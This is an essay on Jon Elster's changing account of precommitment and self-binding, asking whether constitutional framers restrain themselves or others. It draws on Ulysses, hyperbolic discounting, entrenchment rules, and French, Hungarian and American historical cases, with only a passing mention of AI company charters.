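# Do constitutions bind their makers or only others? Jon Elster's change of mind and the pledges of AI founders

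## Ulysses at the mast and Elster's first account of self-binding

Precommitment means acting now to rule out, penalize or delay a choice one might make later. A smoker does this by throwing away the last packet, and a saver by choosing an account that allows no withdrawals before December. Political writers have long described constitutions as restraints that a people puts on itself in calm times to guard against its own conduct in worse ones. The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster gave that idea its best-known modern form in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he largely gave it up because he had come to think that people who write constitutions mostly restrain others.

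Whether Elster was right the first time or the second depends on who bears the burden of a rule. People who impose a restriction bind themselves if they bear its burden, and bind others if it falls on a rival, a minority or whoever holds office afterwards. Different clauses of the same constitution can do either. So can those of a company's charter, which is why the argument now also bears on the founding documents of AI companies.

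### The story

In the twelfth book of Homer's *Odyssey*, the goddess Circe warns Ulysses (Odysseus in the Greek) that his ship will pass the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths. He wants to hear them and live, so on her advice he stops his crew's ears with wax, has the men tie him hand and foot to the mast, and tells them to add more rope if he begs for release. When the song starts, he frowns and nods at them to untie him, but two of them get up and tie him tighter while the rest keep rowing. Once the ship is out of earshot, the men take out the wax and untie him.

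Ulysses at the mast is an unusually clear case of self-binding. He both gives the order and is restrained by it. A goddess has told him when he will lapse and what he will want, and his instructions cover exactly that situation, including his own attempt to cancel them. The crew obey, and they aren't tempted themselves because they cannot hear the song. The danger is also short, so nobody has to ask whether the order still makes sense ten years later. Yet even here Ulysses restricts other people as well as himself, since he decides that only he will hear the Sirens, though he does this for the crew's own good.

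Ulysses gives his sailors two conflicting sets of orders. Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, an essay that shares its title with Elster's book of 2000, recalls asking graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. The economist Schelling (1982) answered this for everyday cases in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*. A friend who holds a drinker's car keys usually feels obliged to the sober man who handed them over, because the sober man will want an explanation tomorrow. But Schelling noticed a bias in his own reasoning, because he wrote about these matters only when awake and the self that would rather stay in bed went unrepresented. The comparison with Ulysses assumes a cognitive asymmetry, which is a safe assumption when there are Sirens: the self who ties the knot is lucid and the self who strains against it is not.

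### What counts as binding oneself

In 1979 Elster was writing about weakness of will, and he used politics only as an illustration. Ulysses was not fully rational, since he needed the ropes, but he was not merely passive either, since he thought of using them. Elster described this as "being weak and knowing it" and called for a theory of imperfect rationality to cover it. He did not define self-binding in a single sentence. *Ulysses Rebound* (Rothwell, 2025), a philosophy dissertation that reads the text closely, sets out five criteria that Elster thought any definition would have to respect. The first comes closest to a definition: to bind oneself is to carry out one decision now in order to raise the probability of carrying out another decision later.

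The words "in order to" make purpose essential to self-binding. A smoker who stops buying cigarettes so that he won't smoke next week has bound himself, but one who leaves the packet at home by mistake has not, even though he may smoke just as little.

Elster also required the act to remove at least one option that was open before. A patient who fears misusing a medicine meets this condition by asking the pharmacist to hand over a few pills at a time. In an example from Rothwell's *The Constitution of Theseus* (2017), a wine lover who lays down a bottle to age does not meet it, because he can still open the bottle any evening he likes. Elster admitted that the condition looked ad hoc, but he needed it because every act of saving or waiting would otherwise count as self-binding.

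Whether a constitution meets the condition depends on how strictly the condition is read. In the 2017 thesis, Rothwell takes it to require irreversibility and argues that Prohibition never truly removed the option of legal drink, because the United States ratified the Eighteenth Amendment in 1919 and repealed it in 1933. That reading is stricter than Elster's wording. Elster counted a smoker's telling his friends that he is quitting as a change in his options, because he could no longer smoke without sarcastic remarks. By the same reasoning, the Eighteenth Amendment did remove an option, legalising the liquor trade by ordinary statute. Rothwell comes closer to this view in the later dissertation, complaining that the literature treats physical removal as the only kind of bond, although Elster himself thought it impractical in most everyday cases.

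The bond must also work through the world outside the agent's head. Locking the cigarettes in someone else's cupboard qualifies. Resolving very firmly not to smoke does not; Elster called such resolutions "decisions to decide" and expected little of them, since a person who has failed before has good reason to expect failure again. (Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, later asked whether a friend who keeps the car keys counts as an outside mechanism at all, given that friends use judgment.)

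Binding oneself must also take less effort than the act of will it replaces. Schelling knew he would want to watch the late film, so he asked for a hotel room without a television, which was easier than resisting the film at midnight. A chain smoker who plans to build up willpower at the gym before quitting gains nothing if going to the gym takes as much willpower as quitting.

Finally, Elster required self-binding to be an act, not an omission. Someone who pours his whisky down the sink has bound himself, but someone who grew up in a house without alcohol and never got round to buying any has not, even if he is glad of it, because his reluctance to leave a state does not show that he would have chosen to enter it. Rothwell reports in the 2017 thesis a familiar defence of old constitutions, that a people which could amend its constitution and does not has tacitly agreed to it. That may be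 so, but on Elster's criteria a people does not bind itself by a constitution merely by leaving it alone.

In his lectures, Schelling distinguishes self-binding from ordinary changes in preference, a distinction the five criteria leave implicit. People want different things at breakfast and at dinner, and a warrior by day may be a romantic at night. These moods compete for time and money, but having one is no reason to reject another, and a sensible person plans for all of them. Self-binding begins when someone wants now to frustrate a preference he knows he will have later.

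### Why people do it, and by what means

In *Ulises revisitado*, a 1990s essay that criticises his own earlier views, Elster traces such lapses to passion, the way people discount the future, and strategic dealings with others.

Passion, which for Elster includes drunkenness and craving, can act in several ways. It can distort belief, as when a guest who meant to take a taxi home decides after several drinks that he is fit to drive. It can crowd out every other consideration, as when someone who had resolved to keep calm explodes at the first provocation. It can also make people act against their better judgment, as when a guest takes a cigarette knowing that he should not. These differences matter in practice because a threat of punishment may deter someone who still weighs consequences but not someone who has stopped weighing them.

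Even without passion, people discount the future, valuing a reward less the longer they must wait for it. Orthodox economists assume that the discount is exponential, so that the value of a reward *t* periods away is multiplied by *r*<sup>*t*</sup>, where *r* is a fixed number below one. Many behavioural psychologists hold that it is hyperbolic, so that the value is multiplied by 1/(1 + *kt*), where *k* is a positive constant. The hyperbolic curve falls steeply at first and then flattens, which makes preferences reverse.

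Suppose someone can have 60 dollars on a certain day or 100 dollars two days after it, and let *k* be 1 per day, an unrealistically steep rate that keeps the sums simple. Ten days before the smaller payment, the 60 dollars are worth 60/(1 + 10), or about 5.5, and the 100 dollars are worth 100/(1 + 12), or about 7.7. The person means to wait for the larger sum. The values then change as the day approaches:

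| Days until the 60 dollars fall due | Present value of 60 | Present value of 100 | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5 | 7.7 | wait for 100 |
| 3 | 15.0 | 16.7 | wait for 100 |
| 2 | 20.0 | 20.0 | indifferent |
| 1 | 30.0 | 25.0 | take 60 |
| 0 | 60.0 | 33.3 | take 60 |

The preference reverses even though the rewards are the same and the person has learned nothing new. This could not happen under exponential discounting, because the ratio between the two values stays at 100*r*²/60 on every date, so a person who prefers to wait at the beginning still prefers to wait at the end. The table also shows why a delay alone can help. If the person had to apply for the 60 dollars three days ahead, he would compare 15.0 with 16.7 and wait for the 100.

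Elster did not treat broken resolutions to stop smoking or drinking as proof of hyperbolic discounting, since a surge of craving would explain them equally well. He put more weight on more mundane failures, such as not saving for Christmas, not getting up early or not exercising, and on Saint Augustine's prayer to be made chaste, but not yet.

Strategic time-inconsistency arises when a promise would benefit the person who makes it if others believed it. Elster's example is a firm that would like to promise to dismiss its newest workers first in bad times. The workers want the security, and the firm wants the lower staff turnover that would follow. But when bad times come, the firm will prefer to dismiss its least productive workers, whatever their seniority. The workers foresee this, disbelieve the promise and leave more often, so both sides lose. The firm can make the promise credible by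 letting a union enforce it, though the union will also push up wages, and the firm may decide that this costs too much. The later self who would break the promise is not drunk or weak-willed and reasons as well as the earlier self who made it, whereas the Sirens story depends on the later self reasoning worse.

There are also three means of self-binding. People can make an act impossible. Elster retells the case of a cocaine user who, before a party, gives a neighbour the week's rent and food money with orders not to return it before Monday, however hard she begs. People can also attach a penalty to the act. At a clinic in Denver, patients wrote letters confessing their addiction, and the clinic posted a patient's letter if a random test found cocaine. One doctor addressed his to the state board of medical examiners and asked it to revoke his licence. Or people can delay the act, as members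 of the old Christmas savings clubs did by depositing money they could not touch until late November, for little or no interest.

Only the first of these is strict binding, which makes an act impossible. A penalty or a waiting period is a constraint, which makes the act harder. Delay lets a temper cool, but it cannot make a doubtful promise credible, since the motive for breaking it will still be there when the wait is over. *Ulysses Revisited* (2000), the first part of *Ulysses Unbound*, adds one reason for self-binding, lasting changes of preference, and one means, keeping oneself ignorant that an option exists.

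### From persons to constitutions

Spinoza applied the story to politics long before Elster did. In the *Political Treatise*, he argued that a king's fundamental laws are his permanent decrees, so ministers who refuse an order contrary to those laws are obeying him, as the sailors obeyed Ulysses by leaving him tied. He wrote that kings commonly tell their judges to favour nobody, not even the king, because kings are men and the Sirens' song often captivates them. (In his essay, Elster misattributes the passage to the *Theological-Political Treatise*.) The comparison fits best here, since a king is one person and can give himself orders. Even so, Spinoza did not trust the king to keep his word, and wanted foundations that no king could undermine without provoking most of an armed population.

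Later writers applied the story to the people instead of the king. In 1871 the American senator John Potter Stockton called constitutions "the chains with which men bind themselves in their sane moments". The economist Friedrich Hayek partly endorsed another version, in which Peter when sober binds Peter when drunk.

In his essay, Elster distinguishes a constitution from ordinary law in three ways. It regulates the most fundamental features of political life, it is harder to change, and it prevails where the two conflict. Making a rule harder to change than ordinary rules is called entrenchment, and countries do it in many ways. In Norway, one parliament must propose an amendment and a later one must adopt it. One Bulgarian procedure requires the approval of three quarters of all members of parliament in three votes on three different days. Federal states often also require ratification by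 their member states, and Germany does not allow amendments to its federal structure.

Entrenchment works only if the rule that creates it is hard to change. In Poland after 1989, parliament could override certain rulings of the constitutional court by a two-thirds majority, but an ordinary law set that requirement. A simple majority could have changed the law at any time, so Elster judged the requirement essentially fictitious. He concluded that no parliament can effectively bind later parliaments through ordinary legislation.

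Elster found constitutional counterparts for some of the ways people bind themselves, such as removing an option or delaying it, but almost none for attaching a penalty to it. Constitutions can instead require a large majority, and they can divide powers by giving a decision to a body that the tempted party does not control. An individual has no equivalent of either device.

Elster had not worked any of this out in 1979, when he came to politics while surveying how groups cope with their own inconstancy. He thought a direct democracy, in which citizens vote on everything or can recall their representatives at any moment, would be "incontinent, vacillating and inefficient". Periodic elections could then be a way for the electorate to protect itself against its own impulsiveness, because voters must live with the government they chose until its term ends. But fixed dates tempt politicians to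 put unpopular measures early in the term and popular ones just before the vote. The economist Assar Lindbeck had proposed elections at random intervals as a remedy, and Elster thought these might let the electorate bind both itself and the politicians.

His other example was the independent central bank. The argument for it, which he later called standard, is a case of strategic time-inconsistency. A government announces that it will allow no inflation. If unions and employers believe it and set wages accordingly, the government can then create jobs by expanding the money supply, because rising prices lower real wages and firms hire more people. But unions and employers can foresee this, so they agree on higher wages from the start, and inflation follows without any rise in employment. If the government hands monetary policy to a bank it cannot instruct, it gives up the power to create surprise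 inflation, so unions and employers no longer have that reason to doubt its announcement.

The bank is the stronger of the two examples, because a particular government can decide to give up a power it would otherwise have used. Elster gave the claim about elections no more than a paragraph and made it tentatively. It also conflicted with his requirement that self-binding be deliberate, since voters would have had to choose fixed terms in order to restrain themselves. He later withdrew the example because no electorate had ever done so.

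Elster already conceded in his 1979 book that the Ulysses comparison was only partly valid and that the idea of a society binding "itself" was open to dispute. He was troubled that each generation wants to bind its successors without being bound by its predecessors, a problem he called the paradox of democracy. A constituent assembly owes its privileged position to historical accident, but if every generation wrote its own constitution, it would lose the stability that constitutions exist to provide. He concluded that later generations have no obligation to feel bound by earlier ones and no legitimate right to bind those who follow. If he is right, framers (those who write and adopt a constitution) have a clear right to bind only themselves and their contemporaries, yet most constitutions are meant to last much longer than one generation.

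The main texts, in order:

- 1677: Spinoza compares a king under his own laws with Ulysses.
- 1979: Elster publishes *Ulysses and the Sirens*, which grew out of an article of 1977.
- 1988: Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, takes up the older Ulysses model and the authority of past generations, in a volume that Elster edited with Rune Slagstad.
- 1990s: Elster criticises his own earlier claims in *Ulises revisitado*.
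- 1998 and 1999: Jeremy Waldron attacks the comparison, the second time in *Law and Disagreement*. His target is still the older model.
- 2000: Elster sets out his retreat in full in *Ulysses Unbound*.
- 2002: Scott Shapiro, a legal philosopher, responds to the retreat.
- 2003: Elster (2003), in *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it*, returns to the ambiguities of precommitment and separates its strategic from its nonstrategic forms.
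- 2009: the Hungarian philosopher János Kis re-examines constitutional precommitment.
- 2012: Stephen Holmes comments on Elster's change of mind.

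## Why Elster came to think that framers bind others

Elster's doubts grew firmer over about twenty years. In 1979 he raised them as a caveat in a book about individuals. Ten years later, in *Solomonic Judgements*, he returned to the danger of treating a group as if it were one large person. He made the full argument in *Ulises revisitado*, where he admitted that he had taken the idea of a society binding itself more seriously than it deserved.

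The Colombian journal *Análisis Político* printed that essay in Spanish translation. ConstitutionNet's *Jon Elster*, a profile with a long list of his publications, lists no English article with a matching title, but the essay's references date the original to about 1996. The latest work Elster cites is from 1995, and he describes a volume on addiction, published in 1999, as forthcoming. Sánchez-Cuenca (1997), in *Institutional commitments and democracy*, also cites an unpublished 1996 manuscript by Elster already titled *Ulysses Unbound*. Most of the argument is therefore about four years older than the book that made it known.

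Elster credits part of his change of mind to a remark by his friend and mentor Jens Arup Seip, a Norwegian historian. Seip held that in politics people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others. Elster thought this too stark, but probably nearer the truth than the view that self-binding is the essence of constitution-making. His position still allows that some framers do bind themselves. He supported it with a few examples rather than a count of clauses and, more importantly, with some reasons to expect framers to write rules that bind others.

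### Why a society is not a large Ulysses

A person who precommits is divided too. The woman who left her rent money with a neighbour before a party wanted the cocaine but also wanted the rent paid. Elster argued, however, that a person has a governing part, which can plan far ahead and take steps against the parts that cannot. No individual or group in a society governs in this sense. So when someone says that a nation has bound itself, it is fair to ask who imposed the constraint and who was constrained by it.

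Educated elites once thought of themselves as the planning self and of the populace as the part that needed restraint. Delegates at Philadelphia in 1787 and at Paris in 1789 spoke constantly of the majority's passions. They expected an upper chamber to stay calm partly because its members would be fewer, older and richer men serving longer terms. Elster thought this view had lost whatever force it once had. In a modern society, groups exist side by side, and none has an inherent right to speak for everyone's long-term interest. He added that those who claim to do so are usually opportunists and hypocrites.

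Individuals bind themselves mainly to restrain passion and impulse, but Elster ranked this as the least important reason for constitutional limits. He put the need for stability first and the need to overcome time-inconsistency second.

Elster argued that when an assembly votes for a restriction, the majority is only binding the minority, so the vote is not like a single ruler binding himself. The abbé Sieyès, a leading figure in the French assembly, held that a majority's opinion becomes the general will once it has spoken, which would make such a vote a decision by the whole nation to restrict itself. The assembly took this view seriously enough to keep no record of how many deputies had voted for or against a proposal.

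An American tariff law of 1934 shows how describing a legislature as binding itself can obscure divisions among its members. Congress had passed the Smoot-Hawley tariff in 1930 under pressure from producers. On one common reading, the 1934 law gave the president power over tariffs so that members of Congress could no longer give in to such pressure. Sánchez-Cuenca objects that Congress as a whole did not decide to bind itself. Democrats outvoted Republicans by 274 to 111 in the House and by 57 to 33 in the Senate, and they gave the power to a Democratic president. They also limited it to three years and to tariff cuts of at most half. The Democrats gave up some of their own power, but so did the Republicans, most of whom had voted against the law.

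### The king's troops

In Elster's simplest historical example, the framers bound the king, not themselves. In July 1789, while the assembly that would write France's first constitution sat at Versailles, Louis XVI massed troops around the town. In September he summoned a regiment from Flanders. These moves provoked two turning points of the revolution, the Paris rising of 14 July and the events of 5 and 6 October, and the assembly prevailed. Having learned from this, it used the constitution of 3 September 1791 to forbid the executive, meaning the king, to let troops pass or stay within 30,000 toises (about 59 kilometres) of the legislature unless the legislature requested or authorised it.

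The king had no part in making this rule. Elster notes that the constitution gave him a veto, but he could not veto the constitution itself. The rule did not restrict the deputies, because it made an exception for troops that the legislature wanted, so they could lift the ban whenever it suited them. If they had barred troops even at the legislature's own request, they would have restricted later deputies as well as the king.

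A parliament that restricts the executive may still be binding itself if the executive comes from its own majority. Elster's example is the Czech parliament, which in 1992 barred the government from running the central bank. The ministers came from the same majority that voted for the ban. Louis XVI, by contrast, inherited his office and had opposed the assembly for two years.

### Fifty-one votes and sixty-seven

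The French rule had an obvious target, but most constitutional rules apply to everyone, so it is harder to see whom they restrain. Elster imagines a case in which 51% of the framers want constitutional protection for property but fear that this will soon be a minority view in the population. They could pass an ordinary law, but the next majority would repeal it. So they use their 51% to write the protection into the constitution, together with a rule that only a 67% majority can remove it.

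The effect is easiest to follow in an assembly of 100 members that later votes on repeal:

| Members for the protection | Members against | If it is an ordinary law | If repeal takes 67 votes | Whom the 67-vote rule stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 49 | stands | stands | nobody yet |
| 49 | 51 | falls | stands | a majority of 51 |
| 40 | 60 | falls | stands | a majority of 60 |
| 34 | 66 | falls | stands | a majority of 66 |
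| 33 | 67 | falls | falls | nobody |

On the day of adoption, entrenchment changes nothing, because the 49 opponents could not have repealed an ordinary law either. It matters only later, because the opponents must gain eighteen votes to repeal the protection instead of two. The supporters can shrink from 51 members to 34 and still block repeal. They give up nothing they want as long as they still want the protection.

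Whether any of this is self-binding depends on how opinion shifts. If the supporters fall from 51 to 34 because 17 of them have changed their minds, those 17 are restrained by an obstacle they put up themselves. But by Elster's test of purpose, they bound themselves only if they foresaw that they would change their minds and wanted to stop themselves from acting on the change. In his example, they feared other people's opinions.

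Majority opinion can also shift without anyone changing his mind, because more people get the vote. Elster points out that where few people can vote, a majority of framers may speak for a minority of the population, and may try to bind the larger electorate they expect. Imagine a country of 1,000 adults in which 500 can vote, and 350 of those voters favour a constitutional protection. That is 70%, enough to pass it even if adoption and repeal both require two-thirds. If the other 500 then get the vote and all oppose it, the opponents number 650, or 65%, and still cannot repeal it. The 350 who voted for the rule still support it, so it thwarts only other people. Elster cites the historian Thornton Anderson, who thought that the American framers did something like this when they protected property against the propertyless majorities they expected.

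The same table also shows why constitutions make credible promises. Countries usually adopt a constitution by simple majority and then require more than that to amend it. Ordinarily, the easier a promise is to make, the easier it is to take back. Sánchez-Cuenca argues that constitutions avoid this problem because 51 votes out of 100 can make a promise that 66 cannot withdraw. This is an advantage for people who lend money to the state, but it is also exactly what the 66 object to.

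He also distinguishes between making a rule hard to change and what the rule requires, which helps in deciding whom a clause restrains. Suppose a devout government amends the constitution to close the shops on Sundays. It has made the rule hard for itself to repeal, but it never wanted to open a shop, so the ban falls on others and is, in Sánchez-Cuenca's words, "a sheer exercise of authority". Now suppose a government amends the constitution to forbid subsidies to state-owned firms, because the firms do not believe its threats to stop covering their losses. This government has given up something it would itself be tempted to do. Both governments use the same amendment procedure, but only the second binds itself as Ulysses did.

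Elster considered one way to stop framers from writing rules that favor their own side. If a constitution took effect only after, say, ten years, the framers could not tell who would benefit from it, and partisan motives would matter much less. He called the idea utopian and probably undesirable, since countries tend to write constitutions in a crisis, when they cannot wait.

### What a rule does and why it exists

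Elster agreed that the 67% rule could be good for the country, including for the people it frustrates, as a defender of the older view might argue. But he denied that this settled anything about self-binding. He separated three uses of the precommitment idea, which he called functional, explanatory and normative.

In the functional use, one asks whether an existing rule restrains political actors in a beneficial way, whoever made it and for whatever reason. Elster's best example concerns majorities whose preferences form a cycle. Imagine three equal groups choosing among constitutions A, B and C. One group ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the last C, A, B. Two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Under simple majority rule, a majority will always favor replacing whatever constitution is in force. If change takes 67%, each proposal falls just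 short and the existing constitution stays. Elster cites a more general proof that, under fairly weak conditions on people's preferences, a 64% rule excludes such cycles. The drawback is that sometimes no proposal wins, which would be serious for an annual budget but matters less when a constitution is already in place.

As far as Elster knew, no assembly had required large majorities for that reason. Framers also introduced delays to let passions cool, not to protect people who discount the future hyperbolically from their own reversals of preference. A rule that two successive parliaments must pass an amendment can have that effect, but economists described this kind of reversal only in 1955.

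In the explanatory use, precommitment explains why a rule exists only if the people who voted for it meant to restrict their own freedom of action and that of people who would later be in the same position. Evidence of the rule's good effects cannot establish this. It requires evidence of what the framers intended, such as their debates or the alternatives they rejected.

Elster admitted that he had confused these two questions in 1979. Fixed terms may well protect voters against their own impulsiveness, but he had treated that effect as the explanation for periodic elections. The mistake embarrassed him because one of his aims in *Ulysses and the Sirens* was to argue against explaining institutions by their useful consequences. He thought that if voters lost the power to recall their representatives at will, the explanation surely had more to do with what politicians wanted than with what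 voters wanted.

Others had also explained limits on power as self-binding. In the French assembly, the deputy Lally-Tollendal praised the two houses of the British parliament for giving back to the crown executive powers that they had taken over in troubled times. He said the houses had wanted to defend the people against themselves. Two centuries later, the economic historians Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued that English parliamentary interests had limited their own tendency to act arbitrarily by keeping the monarchy and balancing it. Elster thought the same objection applied to both claims. The fact that a parliament ended up with less power than it could have had does not show that it wanted to protect anyone from itself.

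The normative use concerns whether a constitution should include new rules, such as guaranteeing the independence of state broadcasters, limiting politicians' terms or requiring a balanced budget. An advocate has to show that the matter needs regulating and that an ordinary law would not be enough. The advocate's motives do not decide whether the rule should be adopted. One Norwegian party proposed, unsuccessfully, a constitutional amendment to set aside oil revenue above a certain level for future pensions. The declared aim was the welfare of later generations, though Elster suspected that the party cared more about the votes of the elderly. The amendment might have been good policy anyway, but it would have been a poor example of a society protecting itself.

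The balanced-budget amendment, much debated in the United States in the 1990s, shows how the questions interact. Elster, who admitted that he did not know the debate well, thought its main rationale was that Congress could not resist lobbies asking for money. He also found it conceivable that members of Congress procrastinate, always planning to balance the budget later. The amendment could then help them keep to their own plans, perhaps on condition that it took effect only in the next Congress. Sánchez-Cuenca disagreed. Economists dispute whether deficits do much harm, so in his view the amendment would mainly let people who oppose an active state constrain people who think some borrowing useful. The same text would therefore restrain its own supporters if Elster's speculation about procrastination is right, but their opponents if Sánchez-Cuenca is right.

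### Rules that people can undo

Elster also came to doubt that constitutions can bind at all. In *Ulysses Unbound*, as Rothwell quotes him, he wrote that they may bind others, and then that they "may not have the power to bind in the first place". Framers usually make a constitution difficult, but not impossible, to change.

Even a clause that allows no amendment does not strictly bind people, because they can always act outside the constitution. In 1962 General de Gaulle secured direct election of the French president by going straight to a referendum, under an article that most jurists thought did not apply to constitutional amendments. The article of the German constitution that protects certain basic principles from amendment does not list itself among the protected clauses. An individual can give his money to a bank that will refuse to return it before an agreed date. Elster argued that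 a society has no comparable outside enforcer, except international bodies with some power to enforce, such as the International Monetary Fund.

Making a constitution too hard to change can also be a mistake. Alexis de Tocqueville, who sat on the committee that drafted the French constitution of 1848, thought it less dangerous to make orderly change easy than to try to make a form of government eternal. He compared the French to lunatics who should not be tied up, in case the restraint drives them into a fury. At Philadelphia, George Mason declared a mortal hatred of paper money but still declined to forbid it, because he could not foresee every emergency and did not want to tie the legislature's hands. He observed that the last war could not have been fought under such a ban.

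The two claims are consistent if we distinguish strict binding from constraint. A constitution that strictly binds no one can still constrain others. The 67-vote rule doesn't make repeal impossible, but it does prevent a majority of 66 from repealing.

Rothwell thinks Elster changed his mind too soon. She argues that he mistook the conditions of individual rationality for the limits of the concept of commitment, and so assumed that a real commitment must be self-imposed. In her view, things other than their own choice can commit people, so a constitution may commit citizens who never chose it. She may be right, but her argument bears on whether citizens today have reason to treat the constitution as theirs, which is not Seip's question. It doesn't refute the observation that the framers were mostly trying to restrict other people.

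### What Elster kept

Elster still thought that framers sometimes bind themselves. He called the Hungarian assembly's decision in 1989–90 to create a powerful constitutional court an explicit act of self-binding. He also kept the argument for independent central banks, with good reason. That argument rests on strategic time-inconsistency, where nobody is foolish, whereas his point that a society has no governing part counts only against the picture of a wise self restraining a foolish one.

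The political scientists Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi had attacked even this, arguing that the pressures that push a state into bad decisions will also push it into bad commitments. In Przeworski's version of the story, as Sánchez-Cuenca relates it, Ulysses gave his orders before he heard the Sirens, whereas real governments have been listening to them for years. A government that needs a television station's support, for example, may commit itself to keeping out the station's competitors. Elster answered that pressure is only one source of bad policy. Ministers who care only about the public good can still have a reason to create surprise inflation, and everyone else will foresee it. Such ministers are under no pressure to choose a bad commitment, but they lack a way to make a good one believable.

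Elster conceded more where the problem is lasting prejudice. He thought Bulgaria needed strong constitutional protection for ethnic minorities because hostility to Turks was entrenched. But the majority in the constituent assembly shared that hostility, so the 1991 constitution protected minorities less than any other new constitution in Eastern Europe. Much of the protection it did give came from pressure by the Council of Europe. Elster concluded that framers may guard against a sudden passion, but that we should not expect them to guard against a permanent one. Tocqueville had made a similar joke about American towns, which left the press free but censored the theatre. He said that communities, like individuals, give in to their strongest passions and guard carefully against tastes they do not have.

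Outsiders can try to protect a people through its constitution, as the Western occupying powers did in West Germany in 1949 by pressing for a decentralised state. The Americans went further in Japan and wrote the 1946 constitution themselves. Elster refused to call this self-binding, even if the Germans and the Japanese were better off for it, since people can benefit from a restraint they did not impose on themselves. He took the same view of a minority that writes a constitution to save the majority from itself. Many of the American framers saw their work this way, though they may simply have been protecting themselves from the majority.

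A looser sense of self-binding also survives his criticism. Elster's explanatory use of the term covered restrictions both on those who vote for a rule and on people who will later be in the same position. These successors did not make the rule, so calling it self-binding is a stretch. But a finance minister who takes office twenty years after a central bank became independent will have the same trouble as her predecessors in making a promise about inflation believable. She has the same reason they had for giving up the power, and could welcome a rule she did not help make. The 66 opponents in the property example have no such reason. A rough test for an entrenched rule is therefore whether the people it now restrains would have grounds to adopt it, given their own situation and aims.

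Elster also accepted that a rule's effects can explain why people keep it, even when they do not explain why anyone introduced it. His example was the second chamber of parliament, which people have justified in different ways at different times. A property clause written to frustrate future voters might survive in the same way. Firms and families plan further ahead if they trust that certain rights will last. The American judge Richard Posner argued that if a bare majority could seize a minority's wealth, people would spend enormous sums seeking or resisting such laws. Later voters might keep the clause for these reasons while deploring the motives of the men who wrote it.

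These ideas do not amount to a finished theory. In *Coda*, the closing chapter of *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster (2000) described the book as an exploration of themes and wrote that he still had nothing like a systematic account.

In his essay of the 1990s, Elster had listed strategic interaction as one of several reasons for self-binding. In a 2003 article in the *Texas Law Review*, he made the difference between strategic and nonstrategic precommitment a topic in its own right, and he took up the traditional claim that precommitment is a cold decision made to forestall hot ones. That claim fits Ulysses but not a firm that lets a union enforce its promise about layoffs. It is also hard to apply to constitutions, for the same reason that Elster had dismissed his ten-year delay as utopian. Countries tend to write constitutions in a crisis, so the framers may be in the grip of passion and their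 successors may be calmer.

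## Historical cases of framers who bound themselves, and of framers who did not

Whether framers bound themselves or others depends on who voted for the rule, whose conduct it restricted, and whether those who voted for it expected to be among the people restricted. Historians can usually establish the first two from the voting record and the text, but they have to infer the third from speeches, letters and circumstances. Elster has changed his own reading of some of the best-known cases.

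### The deputies who barred themselves

On 16 May 1791 the French Constituent Assembly was about to settle the powers of the legislature that would replace it. Robespierre asked it to first bar its own members from that legislature. He argued that deputies would design the legislature better if they were about to return to private life than if they might soon sit in it. The motion passed unanimously, according to Elster's *Clearing and Strengthening the Channels of Constitution Making*.

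The deputies made a rule that excluded themselves. If Robespierre meant what he said, they gave up future seats in the legislature so that they would judge better while designing it, since a man who cannot join the legislature has less reason to make it too powerful. Their purpose differed somewhat from that of Ulysses, who bound himself to prevent a later action. Elster (1995), in *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process*, accepted roughly Robespierre's explanation, writing that the deputies wanted to shield themselves from institutional interest, meaning the wish of an institution's members to see it powerful.

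In his later Paris lectures, *Les décisions collectives (suite)*, Elster (2011) gave a longer and less flattering list of motives. Robespierre wanted a legislature of novices, which would leave real power with the radical clubs. Deputies on the right hoped that a weak legislature would let the king reassert himself. Others expected to lose the election and were glad of an excuse not to stand. The Comte de Mirabeau had counted on this last motive in December 1790, when he secretly recommended such a decree to the king as a way to weaken the next assembly. He reckoned that deputies with no hope of re-election outnumbered those with a good claim to it, and would gladly use a legal bar to hide their weakness.

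Objecting was also risky. *Discussion sur la motion de M. Pétion sur la non-réeligibilité*, the printed debate (speakers Lavenue, Foucault de Lardimalie and colleagues), records that most of the Assembly twice rose to demand an immediate vote. One member called for a roll call so that everyone would know who wanted to be re-elected. Jacques-Guillaume Thouret, speaking for the constitutional committee, said that many in the minority did not want the majority's most effective members back.

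Elster still allows that some deputies were sincere. But if Mirabeau counted correctly, most deputies gave up nothing, and the decree mainly restricted a popular and able minority. The historian François Furet thought the decree let Robespierre sideline experienced opponents and gave more weight to the militants of Paris. So even framers who vote unanimously to exclude themselves can be acting partly to exclude others.

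It also restricted people who had no vote in the Assembly. Thouret, speaking about re-election in general, objected that the people had a right to choose their representatives freely. He imagined the constitution telling voters that the good citizens they had elected two years earlier were now ineligible merely because they had already served well.

The deputies were much stricter with their successors. Under the amendment rules of 1791, the next two legislatures could not propose any change to the constitution. After that, three legislatures in a row had to ask for the same change, and only the fourth, enlarged by 249 members, could make it. With elections every two years, the earliest possible revision was about ten years away. Jeremy Bentham mocked the idea that 1,200 men who had quarrelled for two and a half years had suddenly become infallible. The Assembly dissolved itself on 30 September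 1791, and its successor, according to Wikipedia's *Self-denying Ordinance (French Revolution)*, lasted less than a year, so the rules had no time to work.

### A court in Hungary and an override in Romania

Elster has given different accounts of why Hungary created a constitutional court in 1989–90 with the power to strike down acts of parliament. In 1995 the court puzzled him, because he thought parliaments that write constitutions usually keep power for themselves, yet the Hungarians had given away some of their most important powers. He suggested that they might not have foreseen how strong the court would become. About a year later, in *Ulises revisitado*, he called creating it an explicit act of self-binding. These accounts are hard to reconcile, because people cannot deliberately bind themselves with powers they did not foresee.

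The third account comes from Elster's *The Political Psychology of Constitution-Making*, written in 2014 or later. In the Round Table Talks of 1989, where the regime negotiated with the opposition, Communist leaders insisted on a strong court in case they lost the first free elections. They correctly predicted that a hostile parliament would pass harsh laws to punish the old regime and that the court would strike those laws down.

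On this reading, the court was insurance, meant to bind the Communists' successors. Still, the Communists had some hope of winning. Elster notes that they, their opponents and foreign observers all overestimated their popularity. If they had won, the court would have restrained them too, so they accepted some risk to their freedom of action in exchange for protection against their opponents. Insurance does not explain why the opposition agreed to a court that would restrain its own majority. Some of its members may have wanted that restraint, or they may have misjudged the court, as Elster first suspected.

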